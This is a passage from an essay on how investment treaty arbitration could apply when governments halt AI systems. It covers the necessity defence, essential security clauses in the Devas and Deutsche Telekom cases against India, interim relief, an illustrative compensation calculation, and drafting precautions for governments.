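The requirement that a peril be "imminent" is hard to meet for risks that may lie years ahead. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is shown to be certain and inevitable. Most warnings about advanced AI concern probabilities. If a government halted a system because it saw a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would have an excellent reason, but its plea of necessity would fail. Even if such a plea succeeds, it excuses the state only while the emergency lasts, and the state may still owe compensation.

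### Essential security clauses

Many treaties contain an exception for a state's essential security interests. This exception is easier to use than the necessity defence, because a measure that falls within it does not breach the treaty. Its scope depends heavily on its wording, as two claims against India show.

In 2005 Devas, a company in Bangalore with foreign shareholders, leased capacity on two satellites from the commercial arm of India's space agency. In February 2011 the Indian cabinet's security committee decided to annul the lease. It said the country needed the spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces, but also for railways, other public services and "societal needs". Deutsche Telekom and shareholders from Mauritius sued under separate treaties.

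| | Devas shareholders | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | India-Mauritius | India-Germany |
| What the clause allows | Action "directed to the protection of" essential security interests | Restrictions "to the extent necessary" to protect them |
| What the tribunal asked | Did the measure relate to essential security? | Was it mainly aimed at security and objectively required, given the alternatives? |
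| Result | Defence succeeded for 60 per cent of the spectrum | Defence failed |

The Devas tribunal was willing to defer to India on national security, which it said relates to "the existential core of a State", and it placed a heavy burden of proof on an investor who challenges such a decision. But India had mixed military with civilian purposes and had never assigned a definite part of the spectrum to its armed forces. A majority therefore estimated that security could justify no more than 60 per cent of the taking, and held that India owed compensation for the other 40 per cent. IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) reports that the third arbitrator, David Haigh, would have rejected the defence entirely because he thought India's only settled aim had been to get out of the contract cheaply. The Hague Court of Appeal (2021) refused to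 annul the award.

The tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case examined the evidence more strictly. In its interim award, published in the files of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, it noted that the armed forces had agreed in December 2009 to look for other ways to meet their needs, but that India never showed the result of the search. Newspapers had meanwhile reported that Devas had obtained the spectrum too cheaply. None of the senior officials directly involved in the decision testified. According to IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal*, the tribunal found the annulment arbitrary and criticised India for never letting Devas or Deutsche Telekom answer its concerns. A Swiss court upheld the award by three votes to two.

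The different wording explains only part of the gap. The tribunals also read the same history differently, so a government cannot be sure how three arbitrators will interpret its files several years later.

The Indian cases suggest that a government ordering an AI halt should keep its reasons separate. If one order cited attacks on power grids, the protection of jobs and support for local companies, a tribunal could split it in the same way. The danger must also be serious enough, because the Deutsche Telekom tribunal held that essential security interests go to the core of a state's security, which excluded even disaster management. A system that helps attackers disable a power grid would probably meet that test, but one that gives bad medical advice would not. White & Case suggest that a state might ban a system over politically biased answers, but such a ban would be hard to defend as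 a security measure under the same test.

Other tribunals have been more lenient. White & Case cite *Global Telecom v. Canada*, in which the arbitrators deferred considerably to Canada's decision to stop a foreign investor, on security grounds, from taking voting control of a telecoms company. Huawei's claim against Sweden may be a closer guide. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who presided over Deutsche Telekom's case, also presides over Huawei's, according to ICSID.

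Some clauses let the state itself decide what its security requires. The American treaties with Uruguay (2005) and Rwanda (2008) protect measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security, so a tribunal could at most ask whether the state was acting in good faith. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea goes further, because a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a government invokes it. South Korea could therefore halt an American AI system on security grounds with little risk of an award against it.

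### Could a tribunal order a system switched back on?

An AI company would probably rather have its system running again than receive damages years later. Arbitrators can order interim measures while a case is pending, although ICSID's convention only lets a tribunal "recommend" them. Many tribunals have treated their recommendations as binding. To get such measures, the company normally has to show that the matter is urgent and that money could not repair the harm.

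Money can repair the harm from lost sales, so most developers would fail this test. A small company facing bankruptcy would have a better argument. In *Occidental v. Ecuador*, an American oil company asked a tribunal to protect its chance of returning to an oil field after Ecuador cancelled its contract. The tribunal refused in 2007, reasoning that damages would be an adequate remedy.

Tribunals also form too slowly for an emergency. Vattenfall's took about seven months, by which time a short halt would be over. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day, but only if the treaty allows claims under the Chamber's rules.

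Newer US treaties, including the agreement with South Korea, forbid a tribunal from suspending the measure the investor is challenging. They also limit the final award to money or the return of property, and the state may always pay instead of returning the property. Older treaties usually lack these limits, so a tribunal might be able to order a government to lift an AI halt.

An arbitral tribunal that ordered a government to lift an AI halt would have little means of making it obey, since courts abroad must enforce only the financial part of an ICSID award. In *Perenco v. Ecuador*, the tribunal told Ecuador in 2009 to stop collecting a disputed oil levy while the case continued, but Ecuador went on seizing the company's oil. A government that refused to lift a halt might owe more, but the system would stay off. A developer that wants its system back has a much better chance in the national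 courts, which can suspend or annul the halt.

### What a claim might be worth

The figures in this example are invented. A foreign developer has a local business that earns a net 500 million euros a year from one AI system, and it could have expected this income for eight more years. It has spent 300 million euros on the business because a minister assured it in writing that the system could stay on the market. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the lost income has a present value of:

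500 × (1 − 1.10⁻⁸) ÷ 0.10 = about 2,667 million euros

What the state would have to pay depends on the kind of halt and on what the tribunal decides:

| Outcome | Compensation (million euros) |
|---|---|
| Permanent halt, full value of the lost income | 2,667 |
| Permanent halt, 60 per cent of it justified by security, as in Devas | 1,067 |
| Permanent halt, compensation only for spending in reliance on the assurance | 300 |
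| Six-month halt, lost income only | 250 |
| Successful police powers defence | 0 |

The legal questions matter most, but the value also depends heavily on assumptions about the business. If the system would have sold for only three years before a competitor replaced it, the full value falls to about 1,243 million euros. At a discount rate of 20 per cent over eight years, which may be more realistic for such an uncertain business, the value is about 1,919 million. If the company can earn 100 million a year by renting out its chips, the original figure falls to about 2,134 million. Each side would hire experts to defend its own figures, as Vattenfall and Germany did.

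Compensation for reliance is close to what Germany's Constitutional Court required for investments utilities made after the 2010 extension. It repays what the company spent because it trusted the government, but does not guarantee its profits.

### What a government can do beforehand

The simplest precaution is to avoid promising that an AI system may keep running. Ministers who want a foreign company to build data centres may be tempted to offer long-term certainty about permits, power and regulation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists permits, licences and rights to a grid connection among the interests that a treaty may protect, and warns that even legitimate measures can conflict with specific commitments to investors. A government can promise land and electricity without promising anything about which models a company may run there. Britain's 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI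 avoids the problem by stating that it is not legally binding.

A government that requires licences can write the power to halt into them. The licence could name the authority that decides, the events that trigger a halt, how long an emergency order lasts and how soon the company gets a hearing. A developer that accepted these terms could hardly argue later that a halt had defeated its expectations. The terms would not protect the government if it used the power dishonestly or only against foreigners. A licence is also an asset, so a company that loses one may have a stronger claim than a company that never needed one.

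A government may want access to a model to test it before deciding whether to halt it. Lightfoot and colleagues warn that some trade agreements restrict governments' ability to demand technology or algorithms as a condition of doing business. A rule that lets a regulator test a model confidentially is therefore safer than one that makes the developer hand over a copy.

Treaties can exclude halts from arbitration, and tobacco provides a precedent. After Philip Morris sued Uruguay and Australia, the countries of the Trans-Pacific Partnership agreed that a government may refuse arbitration over tobacco control measures. An exclusion for AI would be harder to draft because so many products now contain it. An exclusion for every measure concerning AI could also deprive banks, carmakers and hospitals of protection. A narrower one could cover orders by a named safety authority about systems above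 a stated level of capability. According to Legal 500's *US Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2025), American model treaties have given governments more room to regulate since 2004, including on national security, so the United States might accept such an exclusion.

Most treaties already exist, and a state can't rewrite them alone. If it leaves one, existing investments may stay protected for years under a sunset clause. To be safe, a government also has to check its own investment law, because such laws sometimes offer foreign investors arbitration even when treaty claims are excluded. UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor* (2025) counts at least 99 cases that invoked such laws, 39 of them without any treaty.

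*Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (2026), from CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, proposes removing investor-state arbitration from the more than 2,600 treaties that contain it. That would prevent investor-state claims over AI halts, but it would take far longer than agreeing a narrow exception with the two or three countries whose companies build the most capable AI systems.

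A government can also set compensation rules before it orders a halt. Germany worked out its compensation ten years after closing the reactors, and a Danish court decided only afterwards that the operator TDC NET should be paid for removing Huawei equipment. According to Xu, Huawei had supplied TDC NET since 2011, long before the authorities objected. An AI law could require the state to repay spending it specifically encouraged, but not lost profits, and to pay nothing to a developer that concealed evidence of danger. A treaty tribunal would not have to follow these rules, but investors would have warning of what to expect, and a halt would look less harsh.

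If taxpayers cover a developer's losses whenever its system turns out to be too dangerous, the developer has less reason to be careful about what it builds. But a developer that would get nothing has a strong motive to hide what it knows about the danger. A reasonable compromise is to reimburse what the developer spent on the expectation that it could operate the system, but not the profits it hoped to make.

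Several governments acting together would be in a stronger position than one. If ten countries halted the same system on the same evidence, a tribunal would find it hard to call any of them arbitrary or protectionist. An international agreement on dangerous AI would also give each government an obligation to cite in its defence, as Uruguay had on tobacco. If the developer's home country joined, it could agree that its companies would not bring treaty claims over such halts. Without the home country's agreement, each government would still face its own claim. The developer's losses would also be larger, because it could no longer move its business to a neighbouring market.

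### Why some exposure may be useful

A government that could never be sued over a halt might misuse the power. It could declare a foreign system dangerous to help a national company, or to punish a developer whose chatbot had embarrassed it. S.D. Myers shows that the risk is real, since Canada presented its ban as protection of health and the environment. The prospect of a claim also gives officials a reason to collect evidence and hear the company before they decide. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Turning up the heat on tech investors* (2024) advises states to draft their measures carefully and to be wary of opaque national security grounds.

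The argument supports liability when a government discriminates or acts without evidence, but it supports the largest awards much less strongly. Damages depend on the company's earnings, not the government's conduct, so halting a very successful system in good faith could cost a government more than corruptly halting a minor one. Officials facing an urgent and uncertain danger may then wait for proof until it is too late to act.

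Treaties could let foreign developers sue over a discriminatory or baseless halt, but exclude expropriation claims over a general halt and limit damages to money already spent. A company would still have a remedy against a protectionist government, and a government with good evidence would know roughly the most it might have to pay if the halt proved mistaken.
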